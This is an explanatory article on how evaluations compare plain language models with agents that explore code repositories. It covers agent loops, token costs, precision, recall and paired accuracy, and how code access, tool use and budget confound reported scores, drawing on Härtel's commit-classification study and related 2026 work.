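# Comparing Plain Language Models with Agents That Can Read the Repository

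## Plain models, agents and code repositories

A large language model takes in text and produces text in reply. Researchers use these models for many software tasks, including finding security flaws, sorting code changes by purpose and repairing bugs, and they run them in two main ways. With a plain model, the researcher writes a single prompt containing any code the model will receive, calls the model once and takes the reply as the answer. In an agent, software called a harness lets the model issue commands, such as a search through a project's files, and feeds the results back to it until it answers. Many evaluations compare a plain model with an agent, often with the same model inside both, and report which scored higher. The problem with these comparisons is that the two systems often have access to different code.

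### Tokens, prompts and repositories

Models process text in tokens, which can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, in English. Companies charge by the token, usually at different rates for input (what the sender supplies) and output (what the model generates, including any hidden reasoning before the visible answer). The prompt is the whole input to one call, made up of the instructions, the question, and any code or documents the sender has added.

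The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can handle in one call, including both the prompt and the reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the much larger body of text the model was trained on. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has a window of one million tokens, and some older Anthropic models have windows of 200,000. A large software project can exceed either limit. Anthropic also notes that accuracy falls as the number of tokens grows, so filling the window is not always wise.

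A repository is a project's folder together with the recorded history of its files. Most projects keep that history with a program called Git, and many store it on the website GitHub. A commit is one recorded point in the history, with a unique identifier and usually a commit message, which is a short description by the programmer. Git stores the state of the project at each commit, although GitHub defines a commit as a change to a file or set of files, and most people speak of it that way. Comparing a commit with the one before it produces a diff, a list of the lines added and removed. Someone who has the repository can therefore read what a commit changed and open any other file as it stood at that moment.

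An issue is a post attached to a repository, in which someone reports a problem, suggests an improvement or asks a question. A pull request is a proposed set of changes, which the project's members discuss and then accept or reject. The hosting site stores both, so a copy of the repository made with Git lacks the discussions. When comparing plain models with agents in *Agentic Repository Mining*, Härtel (2026) had to add such material as extra files so that agents without internet access could read it.

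### The agent loop

A language model cannot open a file. It can only produce text, and some of that text may be a tool call, meaning a request that the harness run a particular command. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way:

1. The harness assembles the first prompt from its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's task.
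2. It sends this prompt to the model, which replies with either a tool call or a final answer.
3. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs the command and appends the call and its output to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt to the model, and the cycle repeats.
5. When a reply contains no tool call, the loop ends, and that reply is the answer.

The model retains nothing between calls, so a harness like Codex's simulates memory by sending the entire history again each time. The prompt keeps growing, and the total number of tokens sent grows faster than the number of steps. Prompt caching offsets much of the expense, because when a new prompt begins with exactly the text of an earlier one, the provider can reuse the earlier computation and charge less for the repeated part. The history must still fit in the context window, so when it comes close to the limit, Codex and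 similar harnesses replace older material with a summary, which may drop important details.

Someone also has to decide when to stop a run. Anthropic's guide to building agents on the loop behind Claude Code describes caps on the number of passes and on the money spent. A run that reaches the cap on passes stops with an error and no final answer. Anthropic calls a single pass through the loop a "turn", while Bolin uses the same word for everything between a user's message and the final reply, which may include hundreds of tool calls. "Step" is a less ambiguous word for a single pass. The amount of work in a step still varies, since a model can chain several commands together in one.

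### One commit, two systems

Härtel describes a real commit whose message ends "fix a list.size == 0". Suppose an evaluator asks both systems whether this commit fixes a bug, and allows the answers yes, no and unclear. The two runs that follow are invented, with round token counts, to show the mechanics.

The plain model's prompt holds the labelling guidelines, the question, the three possible answers and the commit message, about 400 tokens in all. The message contains the word "fix" and refers to a specific condition in the code. The model outputs "yes", which is a reasonable reading of the message.

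The agent starts from the same guidelines, question and answers. It gets the commit's identifier instead of the message, and its prompt has about 1,100 more tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. It first runs `git show`, which prints the commit's message and diff. The diff replaces the test `list.size()==0` with `list.isEmpty()` and alters some logging. Both expressions test whether a list is empty, so for an ordinary list the program behaves as it did before. But the project might define its own list type for which the two differ, so the agent searches the repository for a function called `isEmpty`. It finds calls to it but no definition. It then reads part of the changed file, sees that the list is of the ordinary kind, and answers "no". Härtel, who inspected the real diff by hand, also judged the commit to be a cleanup.

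| Model call | Input tokens | Model's output (50 tokens each time) | Tool output added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | Run `git show` | 950 tokens: message and diff |
| 2 | 2,500 | Search for `isEmpty` | 250 tokens: matching lines |
| 3 | 2,800 | Read part of the file | 750 tokens: code around the change |
| 4 | 3,600 | Answer "no" | none |

The most obvious difference between the runs is access to the code. The plain model had only a programmer's brief description of the code, while the agent had the diff, the search results and part of a file. The agent also had longer instructions and made four model calls, compared with one for the plain model. The question and the permitted answers were the same in both runs.

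The agent also costs more to run. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the plain model's answer, with 400 tokens in and 50 out, costs about half a cent. The agent's four calls use 10,400 input tokens and 200 output tokens in total, which cost roughly nine cents. Of the input tokens, 6,800 repeat earlier prompts. If the provider bills all of those at its cached rate of $0.20 per million, the total drops to just under four cents, excluding any charge for storing the cache. That is still about seven times the cost of the plain model's answer.

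The evaluator chose to leave the plain model without code, and another evaluator might well have included it. *Labelling Bug-Fixing Commits with Local Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) asks models the same question with a fixed prompt that includes both the message and the diff, cut to at most ten files and fifty lines per file. With such a prompt, a plain model would have had the decisive lines about `isEmpty` from the start.

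### From answers to scores

An evaluator scores a system by comparing its answers with reference labels, the answers the evaluator treats as correct. Accuracy is the share of all answers that match these labels. It works for any number of categories but does not distinguish between kinds of error. For yes-or-no tasks, evaluators therefore also use measures that focus on one of the two answers, called the positive class. When the task is to find vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit), the positive class is normally "vulnerable", and a system that gives this answer is said to flag the code.

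Precision is the share of flagged items that really are vulnerable. Recall is the share of vulnerable items that the system flags. A cautious system tends to have high precision and low recall, and an eager one the reverse. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In a hypothetical test, a system checks ten vulnerable functions (named blocks of code) and the repaired version of each. It flags eight of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flags six of the repaired ones. Its precision is 8/14, or 0.57, and its recall is 8/10, or 0.80, which gives an F1 of 0.67. It is right about eight vulnerable and four repaired functions, so its accuracy is 12/20, or 60%.

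A program can get an F1 of 0.67 without reading any code. If it flags all twenty functions, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. *AEGIS* (2026) makes this point about a real test set, the balanced part of PrimeVul, which has 435 vulnerable functions and 435 patched ones. Flagging everything there also gives an F1 of 0.67, with a false alarm on every patched function.

Paired accuracy closes that loophole. As *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) recounts, the paired test came in with PrimeVul, which Ding and colleagues published in 2025. Each vulnerable function forms a pair with its own repaired version, and a system earns credit for a pair only if it flags the first and clears the second:

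paired accuracy = pairs with the vulnerable version flagged and the fixed version cleared / all pairs

The two versions differ mainly in the lines the repair changed, so a general impression that some code looks risky is not enough to tell them apart. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) calls the measure a stricter test for this reason.

Suppose that in three of the example's ten pairs, the system flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one. It flags both versions in five pairs, clears both in one, and flags only the repaired one in the last. These outcomes match the earlier totals of eight flags on vulnerable versions and six on repaired ones. The paired accuracy is 30%, and the program that flags everything scores zero on this measure.

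Random guessing averages 50% ordinary accuracy on this balanced set but at most 25% paired accuracy, because a system that flags each function at random with probability p gets a pair right with probability p × (1 − p). A score of 30% on ten pairs is therefore hardly better than chance. *AEGIS* also reports a version of the score that subtracts the share of reversed pairs, which here gives 30% − 10% = 20%. Random guessing produces correct and reversed pairs equally often, so it averages zero on this version.

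None of these measures accounts for the evidence a system had when it answered. If the reference label for the `isEmpty` commit is "no", the agent gains a point and the plain model loses one. Both were given the same task wording, but the agent had the diff and the plain model had only a sentence about it, and a table of results doesn't show that difference. The agent's point may be due to the extra code, to working in several steps or to something else. A plain model with the diff in its prompt might also have answered "no", but the two scores can't show whether it would have.

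## What a fair comparison could mean

Whether the comparison on the `isEmpty` commit was fair depends on what the evaluator wanted to learn. A researcher who wants to know if working in steps helps a model would object that only the agent saw the diff. A manager with ten thousand commits to label might not mind, because fetching the diff is part of what the agent's price covers. Either could also object that the agent cost about seven times as much and that nobody tested the plain model with the same budget.

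Medical statisticians met a similar difficulty in clinical trials. In 1967 Schwartz and Lellouch considered a drug that patients would take for 30 days before radiotherapy and that might make their cancers respond better to it. As Glasziou (2023) recounts, the control group could start radiotherapy either at once or after a 30-day delay. Armitage (1998), in *Attitudes in clinical trials*, explains that with the delay, both groups start radiotherapy at the same time, so the drug is the only difference between them. But in practice doctors would not delay radiotherapy without a reason, so a hospital deciding whether to adopt the drug learns more from controls who start at once. Schwartz and Lellouch called the design with the delay explanatory and the one without it pragmatic. Treweek and Zwarenstein (2009), in *Making trials matter*, add that these are the ends of a continuum, and that a trial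 can be free of bias and still have no relevance outside its own setting.

Evaluators of language models have much the same choice. They can give every system the same information, or they can compare the systems as people would really use them. They can also give every system the same budget.

### Equal information

If the question is what the agent loop contributes, there is a case for giving the agent and the plain model the same information, because a model may answer better simply because it has better evidence. This seems possible, either by putting the relevant code into the plain model's prompt or by confining the agent to a folder that holds only the snippet. Any remaining difference, beyond chance, then comes from how the two systems work.

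Experimental evidence supports the claim that information alone can change a score. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, gave agents in a simulated shop either a written plan for the task or the same number of shuffled words from the shop's policies. The model, tools and loop stayed the same. Across 265 matched pairs of conditions, the real plan raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 1.15 to 13.36. Agents given the shuffled words did not do visibly worse than agents given no added text, so the plan's advantage probably did not arise because the shuffled words confused the agents. The interval is wide and the information was a plan rather than code, but an evaluator has to rule out this kind of effect before attributing a higher score to the loop.

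The main objection to giving both systems equal information is that it prevents the agent from doing what it is for, which is finding code that nobody thought to supply. An agent confined to a folder with one function has nothing to find, so its score is weak evidence of how it would perform in normal use. The reply is that testing the confined agent addresses a narrower question, as the comparison with delayed radiotherapy did. If the agent beats the plain model on the same snippet, then something in its loop, such as rereading the code or running it, was useful in itself.

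Equal information is harder to define. Many repositories are too large for a prompt, so someone has to select what the plain model will read. If evaluators select files with the correct answer in mind, they give the plain model a better selection than the agent may find. If they copy the files the agent read, they give the plain model the results of the agent's search. Either way, the plain model benefits from work that the loop would normally do, and the loop looks less valuable than it is. A comparison with equal information is therefore better suited to measuring what a loop does with code already found than how well it finds code.

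### Each system as people would use it

A buyer, by contrast, must pick one system, will run it in its ordinary configuration, and gets the whole result, regardless of which part of the system produced it. A comparison for buyers should therefore give each system the inputs it would have in practice, even if these differ. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction between "model evaluation", a scientific question for researchers, and "downstream evaluation", which informs a decision about what to use in a product.

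Kapoor and colleagues use NovelQA, a set of questions about novels of 50,000 to over a million words, to show how far costs on a benchmark can differ from costs in real use. The benchmark gives the model the text of a novel followed by all the questions about it. Real users would mostly ask one question at a time, and a model that takes in the whole novel would have to process it again for each. Kapoor and colleagues compared such a model with a system that retrieves only the relevant passages, and the two were about equally accurate. Retrieval cost half as much under the benchmark's arrangement but less than a twentieth as much when questions were asked one at a time, so a buyer who relied on the benchmark would have greatly underestimated the saving.

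Comparing systems as people use them evaluates each system only as a whole. The result doesn't show which part to improve, and it may no longer hold after someone rewrites a prompt. This approach also makes weak baselines easier to justify. An evaluator can give a plain model only the commit message and call that normal practice, even though a one-line command prints the diff.

Evaluators can answer the charge of weak baselines by being strict about what counts as use. Treweek and Zwarenstein want a pragmatic trial to compare the new treatment with the currently accepted one, using no more money or staff than an ordinary clinic has. The equivalent for a plain model is the prompt that a competent person would write for the job, along with any simple script that collects code for it. If nobody would leave out the diff, the evaluator should include it. A buyer can accept not knowing the reason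 for the result, though that is a real drawback.

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider the argument that separating a model from its harness is artificial because people only ever use the two together. They accept this as a description of deployment, but reply that readers also treat benchmark scores as rankings of models, and for that they need to know the harness. The same goes for comparisons between plain models and agents. A buyer can ignore what causes a difference, but the cause matters when a researcher writes that exploring a repository improves classification, because that is a causal claim.

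### Equal budget

*AI Agents That Matter* is also the main source of the demand that evaluators control for cost and test simple baselines. The paper argues that because a language model's answers vary from call to call, an evaluator can raise accuracy just by calling the model repeatedly, especially when good answers are easy to recognise. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a program-writing system whose accuracy rose from close to 0% to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. An agent also makes many calls, so it could beat a single call even if its planning and reflection were useless.

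To test this, they re-ran three published agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems, and compared them with some deliberately simple strategies:

- Retry calls the same model up to five times, until the program passes the example tests.
- Warming does the same but raises the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, from 0 to 0.5.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones when a test fails.

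Warming was not significantly less accurate than the best of the published agents. Two of those agents, Reflexion and LDB, cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that it was still unclear whether debugging and reflection helped with writing code at all.

HumanEval problems are self-contained, so agents had no repository to use, and the budget was the obvious alternative explanation. The result does not directly apply to tasks with a repository, and Kapoor and colleagues say that planning and reflection may help on harder tasks such as SWE-bench, which uses real GitHub issues. Retrying also depends on tests that expose a wrong answer. Commit labeling has no such tests, so the nearest substitute is to ask several times and take a majority vote.

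An agent needs tokens to read the repository, which is a good reason not to cut its budget to match the plain model's. In the `isEmpty` example, the plain model used about 450 tokens and the agent's first prompt alone had 1,500, so an agent with the plain model's budget could not even start. An evaluator can instead raise the plain model's budget and let it vote or reason for longer. If a hundred votes based on the same commit message still come out as "yes", lack of computation was not the problem. The evaluator must also choose whether "equal" refers to calls, tokens, dollars or time, which depends partly on the reason for the comparison. For a buyer, Kapoor and colleagues recommend dollars, together with token counts so that others can recalculate the cost when prices change.

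The paper appeared as a preprint in July 2024, and Kapoor and colleagues published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) is the largest follow-up and shares many of the same authors. It ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks, and reported accuracy against dollars spent and tokens used. Earlier work had rarely allowed such comparisons, since only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of the models on the same harness. More reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most cases, so a larger budget does not guarantee a better score. A fair test should therefore let the plain model use its budget in whatever way works best for it.

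### Dividing the difference

The information and the loop can be separated with some arithmetic. Fix the model, the task and the reference labels, and let S(c, h) be the score when code c is available and the model works in harness h. The usual comparison measures

S(repository, agent) − S(snippet, plain)

Both c and h change between these two scores. The access effect is the change in score from making more code available while the way of working stays the same. The loop effect is the change from working in many tool-using steps while the available code stays the same. To separate them, the evaluator needs the two other combinations. Here are invented scores for all four:

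| Available code | Plain model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Snippet only | 50 | 53 |
| Repository | 62 | 66 |

For the plain model, "repository" has to mean all the relevant code, pasted into the prompt. The total difference is 66 − 50 = 16 points. One way to divide it is to give the plain model more code and then switch to the agent:

access effect + loop effect = (62 − 50) + (66 − 62) = 12 + 4

The other is to switch to the agent while it has only the snippet, and then open the repository:

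loop effect + access effect = (53 − 50) + (66 − 53) = 3 + 13

Both are correct. They disagree by one point about each effect, and this point is the interaction:

interaction = 66 − 62 − 53 + 50 = 1

The interaction is the gain from having the repository and the loop together, beyond what each adds alone. Because it is so small here, the order in which the two are added hardly matters, and repository access accounts for most of the 16 points either way.

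The order can matter a great deal, though. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the plain model scores only 52 with the extra code because it handles a very long prompt poorly, and that the confined agent scores 50, the same as the plain model without the code. If access is added first, the access effect is 2 points and the loop effect is 14. If the loop is added first, the loop effect is zero and the access effect is 16. The interaction is 14 points. Averaging the two orders gives 9 for access and 7 for the loop, but these averages don't show that the loop was useless without the repository. A large interaction is quite plausible here, since a search tool and a large set of files are each of limited use without the other.

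*Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) tested a harness that shortens old tool results when the context window starts to fill up. With the same model and tasks, this harness did much better than the alternative when space was tight, and about the same when there was plenty. The test varied the room in the context window rather than the available code, but it shows that the value of a harness can depend heavily on test conditions.

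Other researchers use the same arithmetic to compare models with harnesses. *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides scores into a model effect, a harness effect, their interaction, and variation between repeated runs. *Harness-Bench* (2026) measures interaction for each model-harness pair, as the distance between the pair's score and the score predicted from the model and harness averages. The definition a paper uses matters because, in a two-by-two table, this distance is a quarter of the interaction as calculated above, or 0.25 points in the first example.

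Repeated runs matter because interactions are hard to measure. Suppose each of the four scores is the percentage of 100 items answered correctly, with independent errors. The standard error is then about 5 points for each score, 7 for the 16-point difference, and 10 for the interaction, which combines all four scores. A one-point interaction would be too small to detect. Using the same items in every cell usually helps, because some of the variation in difficulty cancels.

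In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents*, Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three agent harnesses on 100 SWE-bench tasks, twice each. Moving from the simplest harness to the most elaborate raised the scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while the models differed by at most 5 points within any one harness. The effect of adding an agent loop therefore depends on the harness. The better harnesses also retrieved relevant context for the model, so the way of working and the information in the prompt changed together. The paper counts six reversals in the ranking of the models among nine comparisons, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because three of the six involve a half-point gap, which is one task solved in one run.

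The two-by-two table also does not control for budget. In the first example, the agent beats the plain model by 4 points when both have the relevant code, but it also makes more calls. If the plain model scored 64 when asked twenty times with a majority vote, extra calls alone would be enough to produce half of the loop effect.

### The empty cells

Studies of plain models and agents usually test only two of the four combinations: the plain model with a snippet or other selected context, and the agent with the repository. This comparison can show that one package beat the other, but not that working in steps improved the answers or that the plain model would still have lost with the same code. A tie does not show that neither factor mattered, because a ten-point gain from repository access could be cancelled by a ten-point loss from working in steps.

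With a third cell, the evaluator can make one of the two divisions. Adding the plain model with all the relevant code lets the evaluator compute the access effect first, while adding the confined agent lets them compute the loop effect first. Computing the interaction requires all four cells. An evaluator who can add only one cell should usually choose the plain model with the relevant code, because it needs only one call per item and people might really use such a system.

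Härtel's study has the usual two cells. In one task, sorting 129 commits by the kind of maintenance they perform, the plain model got the commit message and the agent got the full repository. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both, the plain model was right 91.5% of the time and the better of two agent versions 89.9%. Härtel argues that comparable accuracy is "a stronger result" for agents, because they have to find their own context. That is reasonable for someone who would otherwise have to choose what to put in the prompt for each task, but it does not show that the loop is better at judging commits. The agent also had far more code available, which may have made no difference, or may have helped while the loop cancelled the gain.

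In *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization*, Fattha, Chua and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the text of 105 issues and asked which files a fix would change. Without the repository, the plain model had an F1 of 0.199. An agent that explored the repository by writing Python code reached 0.598, and another harness with the same kind of access reached 0.677. Fattha and colleagues acknowledge that the step from 0.199 to 0.598 changes the access, the prompt, the harness and the number of calls all at once. Tokens per issue also rose from about 1,000 to 320,000. The only step in their sequence that changes a single component adds ready-made tools for searching and reading files, and it raised F1 by 0.019, which was not significant.

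The missing cell could matter a lot in this case. Of the paths that the plain model named, 36% were source files that did not exist, an error that a list of the project's files might have prevented. Fattha and colleagues also ran the first stage of Agentless, a published method in which the same model reads the repository's structure along with the issue and names up to five files. This stage has no open-ended exploration and used about 4,000 tokens per issue, yet it scored 0.395, about halfway between 0.199 and 0.598. It is a rough stand-in for the missing cell, because it can name only Python files and its procedure differs from the plain model's in other ways. A plain model that also had the contents of the most likely files might have scored higher.

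## Matching the prompts while the available code differs

Many studies that compare plain models with agents give both systems the same prompts but different amounts of code. The prompts share the same task, guidelines, answer options and output requirements, and differ only where tool use requires it. An agent's higher score then can't be due to clearer guidelines or an extra answer option. It can still be due to the additional code, the loop or the tool instructions, so matching the prompts does not fill the empty cells in the two-by-two table. Härtel's study, the source of the `isEmpty` commit, follows this design closely.

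### The parts that can match

Matching covers the text of the prompt and also the settings of the model:

| Part | What both systems need | Härtel's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Task statement | The same question in the same words | One question per task for every system |
| Guidelines | The same definitions and rules for borderline cases | Text close to what the original human labellers used |
| Answer options | The same list, including any permission to answer "unclear" | The same list with "unclear" always allowed, except in the no-context baseline |
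| Output format | The same form of answer and the same freedom to reason first | Reasoning allowed, except in one variant of the plain model |
| Model | The same dated version | Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Mistral Large 3 on both sides |
| Sampling | The same temperature and output limit | Temperature 1.0 and at most 4,096 output tokens, or 16 for the variant without reasoning |

The freedom to reason is easy to overlook when matching prompts. An agent writes a little reasoning between tool calls, so a plain model that must answer in one word has a disadvantage unrelated to code. Härtel tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a plain model with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 73.1% to 83.6% when it classified repositories and from 87.6% to 91.5% when it classified commits. It made almost no difference on security reviews, and on the fourth task, which concerns lines in bug fixes, the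 variant without reasoning scored 2.3 points higher. The better Sonnet agent scored 87.8% on repositories, which is 14.7 points above the one-word variant but 4.2 points above the plain model that could reason.

Allowing systems to answer "unclear" can matter just as much. In the security-review task, 44 of the 135 items are labeled "unclear", so a system without that option could not score above 67%. All the systems that saw the reviews had the option, but most hardly used it. Llama 3.3 70B answered "unclear" on about 9% of items across the four tasks, far more often than the others, and did best on the reviews, a success Härtel calls almost coincidental.

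The required output format can affect whether a model uses its tools. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) measures how often models call an optional tool under different wordings of a task. On graph problems, Qwen2.5 72B's call rate differed by 0.99 between wordings, so it almost never called the tool under one wording and almost always did under another. The difference fell to zero when every wording ended with the same sentence about the output format. For Llama 8B, it fell from 0.69 to 0.09, but for two other models it changed little or rose slightly.

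A model's name may be an alias for a dated version, so an evaluator should record the date. In *How Should Agents See Code?* (2026), for example, `claude-haiku-4-5` stood for a version dated 1 October 2025. Evaluators should also record the temperature, because at 1.0 a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Härtel collected one answer per item from each configuration, so some of the differences between the systems are due to chance, and measuring how much would require repeated runs.

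### What only the agent's prompt contains

An agent needs a description of its tools, a rule for submitting its answer and usually a limit on its steps, none of which has a counterpart in a plain model's prompt. The evaluator can at least check whether the step limit affected the results. Härtel allowed 50 steps and no agent reached the limit, so the limit can't explain the results. In Fattha and colleagues' study, 116 of 2,205 agent runs reached the limit. The harness then prompted the model to answer from what it had found, and all but one of those runs still produced a usable list of files.

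The other sentences in the agent's prompt can be sorted by whether a system without tools could follow them. It could follow "Check your answer against the guidelines before replying", so that sentence should go into both prompts or neither. "A search returns at most 50 lines" applies only to a system with tools, so it belongs in the agent's prompt alone.

Tool descriptions are harder to match when they include general instructions, as in "Reads a file. Use this to check your answer before you submit it." The first sentence describes the tool, but the second also tells the agent to check its work, which a plain model could do by rereading its supplied context. The evaluator can put the general instruction to check in both prompts and limit the tool description to what the tool does. Otherwise, the agent's score includes any benefit from being told to check its work.

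*AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) classes tool descriptions as behavioural instructions, and Anthropic advises developers to refine them as they would any other prompt. *Automating Android Build Repair* (2025) suggests how much these descriptions can affect results. An agent with specialised tools repaired 74.0% of broken builds on the first attempt. Masking keywords in the tool descriptions lowered this to 63.4%, while masking only the tools' names left it at 73.5%. An agent with just a command shell repaired 54.3%, and adding written guidance on using the tools, but no new tools or code, raised that to 58.9%.

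In *How Should Agents See Code?*, the agents with extra tools for viewing code also received an instruction to use them. The baseline agent lacked these tools, so it could not have followed the instruction. This difference in prompts is legitimate, but the comparison measures the combined effect of the tools and the instruction. A third group with the tools but no instruction would separate the two effects.

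The form in which actions are described can affect the score, even when the description is neutral. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) offered agents the same actions either as named tools with structured arguments or as typed commands. They kept the model, starting state, information and interaction budget the same. On simulated household tasks, Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with the named tools and 56.7 with the commands. On a shopping task, it did better with the named tools, scoring 64.4 compared with 59.5 with the commands.

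*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) reports that vision agents trained with tools behaved much as usual when they wrote tool calls but got no results back. Part of a tool's apparent benefit may therefore come from the habit of writing calls, at least in models trained that way. Matching the prompts cannot remove this difference, because a plain model writes no tool calls.

### Task text that already contains findings

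Two systems can receive identical task text, and the text itself can contain work that the agent would otherwise have done. Suri, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScout*, built a program that rewrites a bug report before an agent sees it:

1. It maps the project's files, classes and functions.
2. A language model selects at most 15 of them that seem relevant to the report.
3. The model reads the code of each one, rates its relevance and notes possible causes and places for a fix.
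4. The program discards the low-rated notes, and the model combines the rest with the original report. The new report includes steps to reproduce the problem, files to examine and hints for the fix.

They tested the reports on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-issue subset of SWE-bench, with a harness called SWE-agent. The agent could read the same repository in every condition. The table shows how many issues it resolved:

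| Agent's model | Original report | Rewritten report | Agent told to enrich the report itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 114 | 125 | 109 |
| GPT-5-mini | 194 | 209 | 177 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 183 | 207 | 158 |

The agents resolved 11 to 24 more issues with the rewritten reports, even though they could have found the same facts in the repository. On one Django issue, an agent failed after 21 steps with the original report and succeeded in six with the rewritten one. DeepSeek R1's gain is the least certain, because another table in the paper lists its starting point as 108, a discrepancy more than half the size of the gain.

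If an evaluator gave such a report to both systems, the prompts would match, but the plain model would also have a digest of the repository. The report may even contain a better model's work. When Qwen3 Coder wrote the reports for DeepSeek R1, the number of resolved issues rose from 108 to 164. The last column of the table shows that the agents did worse when Suri and colleagues asked them to enrich the report themselves, so an extra instruction in an agent's prompt can hurt its performance.

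Fattha and colleagues used a coding agent to write 38 of their 105 issue texts. The agent had seen the fixes, so its texts could have revealed parts of them. To check, they measured what share of the functions, classes and settings in each fix the issue text mentioned. The median was 0.10 for both the agent's texts and the 67 that came with the benchmark. None of the agent's texts named a file that the fix changed, while 7 of the benchmark's texts did. A similar check would be worthwhile in any comparison where the plain model depends on the task text for information.

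### Fixed prompts with different tools

Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, kept the model, harness, task prompts and repository the same and changed only the tools. They ran Claude Code and Codex with three sets of tools:

- The default set has separate tools for reading, searching, editing and running commands.
- The shell set keeps the command shell and the tools for browsing files, but not the editing tools.
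- The single-tool set has only `execute_code`, which runs Python and shell code.

Each agent attempted 93 computing tasks and 100 SWE-bench tasks three times with each set of tools. Yang and colleagues compared the single tool with the cheaper of the other two sets. Success rates differed by at most 2.5 points in the four combinations of agent and task type, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The single tool was 24.6% cheaper for Claude Code on the computing tasks and 19.9% cheaper for Codex on SWE-bench. The other two cost differences were not significant.

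The choice of tools affected these agents' cost much more than their success. This is reassuring for comparisons with plain models, because tools are one of the things an evaluator can't match in those comparisons. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, found a 36.6-point gap for Qwen3-14B. The results might differ because the agents in the tool experiment used much stronger models, or because all of them could run code whichever tools they had.

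The prompts were not quite identical, however. Codex has no switch that turns off its editing tool, so Yang and colleagues added an instruction not to use it. Codex mostly complied, making 7 and 4 recorded edits under the two restrictions, compared with 344 under the default. The instruction could still have changed its behaviour in other ways. Claude Code's editing tool can be switched off, so its results don't have this problem.

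Taking a tool away can also remove information. To address this, *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) replaces a database agent's tool with a read-only substitute that only displays what the tool would have shown. In one setting, removing the tool seemed to make no difference because two large effects cancelled out. Lost information is less of a concern in the coding experiment because every agent could still read any file.

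### Härtel's four classification tasks

Härtel took four human-labeled tasks from earlier research and ran eight configurations on 648 items. Five used plain models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran with reasoning, without reasoning, and with only the item's name or identifier. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 ran with reasoning. The other three were agents, one using Mistral and two using Sonnet. One Sonnet agent used Amazon's built-in format for tool calls, and the other wrote shell commands between tags.

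That makes 5,184 attempts. The name-only variant could not run on the 212 code lines, because there was no sensible way to identify a line without showing it. Another 29 attempts failed, all of them by plain models, which leaves 4,943 valid classifications. Härtel describes what each system could see:

| Task | Items | Plain model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a marked line contribute to a bug fix, or is it something else? | 212 | Part of the diff, with the line marked | The same, plus the repository |
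| Does a review comment discuss a potential security defect? | 135 | The comment, pull request data and discussion | The same, plus the repository |
| What kind of maintenance does a commit perform? | 129 | The commit message | The repository |
| Is a repository an engineered software project of general use? | 172 | A directory listing and the README, a project's introductory file | The repository |

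The difference in available context therefore varies by task. Both systems started from the same central evidence for lines and reviews, but for commits only the agent could see the change itself.

These are the accuracies in percent, leaving out failed attempts:

| Task | Plain Sonnet | Sonnet agent, built-in calls | Sonnet agent, tagged commands | Plain Mistral | Mistral agent | Plain Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
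| Lines | 55.2 | 56.1 | 53.8 | 54.7 | 49.5 | 46.2 |
| Reviews | 59.7 | 59.3 | 63.7 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 65.4 |
| Commits | 91.5 | 89.9 | 89.1 | 89.9 | 89.1 | 93.8 |
| Repositories | 83.6 | 87.8 | 84.3 | 70.9 | 78.5 | 65.9 |

On commits, plain Sonnet got 118 of the 129 items right, and its two agents got 116 and 115. Plain Llama, the cheapest of the three models, did best, getting 121 right from the message alone. Agents had their clearest advantage on repositories, where Mistral gained 7.6 points.

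The two Sonnet agents had the same model, guidelines and repository but wrote their tool calls differently, and their scores are 0.8 to 4.4 points apart. Chance probably accounts for some of that difference. A gap of two or three points between a plain model and an agent is therefore weak evidence about the value of repository access.

The name-only variant labeled 82.0% of the repositories correctly, almost as many as plain Sonnet with the listing and README. Always choosing the most common label would score 52.9%. Sonnet evidently knew many of these projects from training, so either kind of access had less room to improve accuracy. The same variant did worse than always choosing the most common label on reviews (31.9% against 36.3%) and commits (45.2% against 50.4%), so there is no sign that it remembered those answers.

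### When a difference is small enough to ignore

All the systems classified the same items, and some items are harder than others. Härtel allowed for this with a hierarchical model, fitted separately to each task:

probability that system a is right about item s = logistic(ability of a + ease of s)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. Averaging these probabilities over a task's items gives a system's estimated accuracy. The method produces a distribution of plausible differences between two systems, and Härtel treated systems within five percentage points of each other as practically equivalent. This is more informative than a significance test, because a non-significant difference may only mean that there was too little data.

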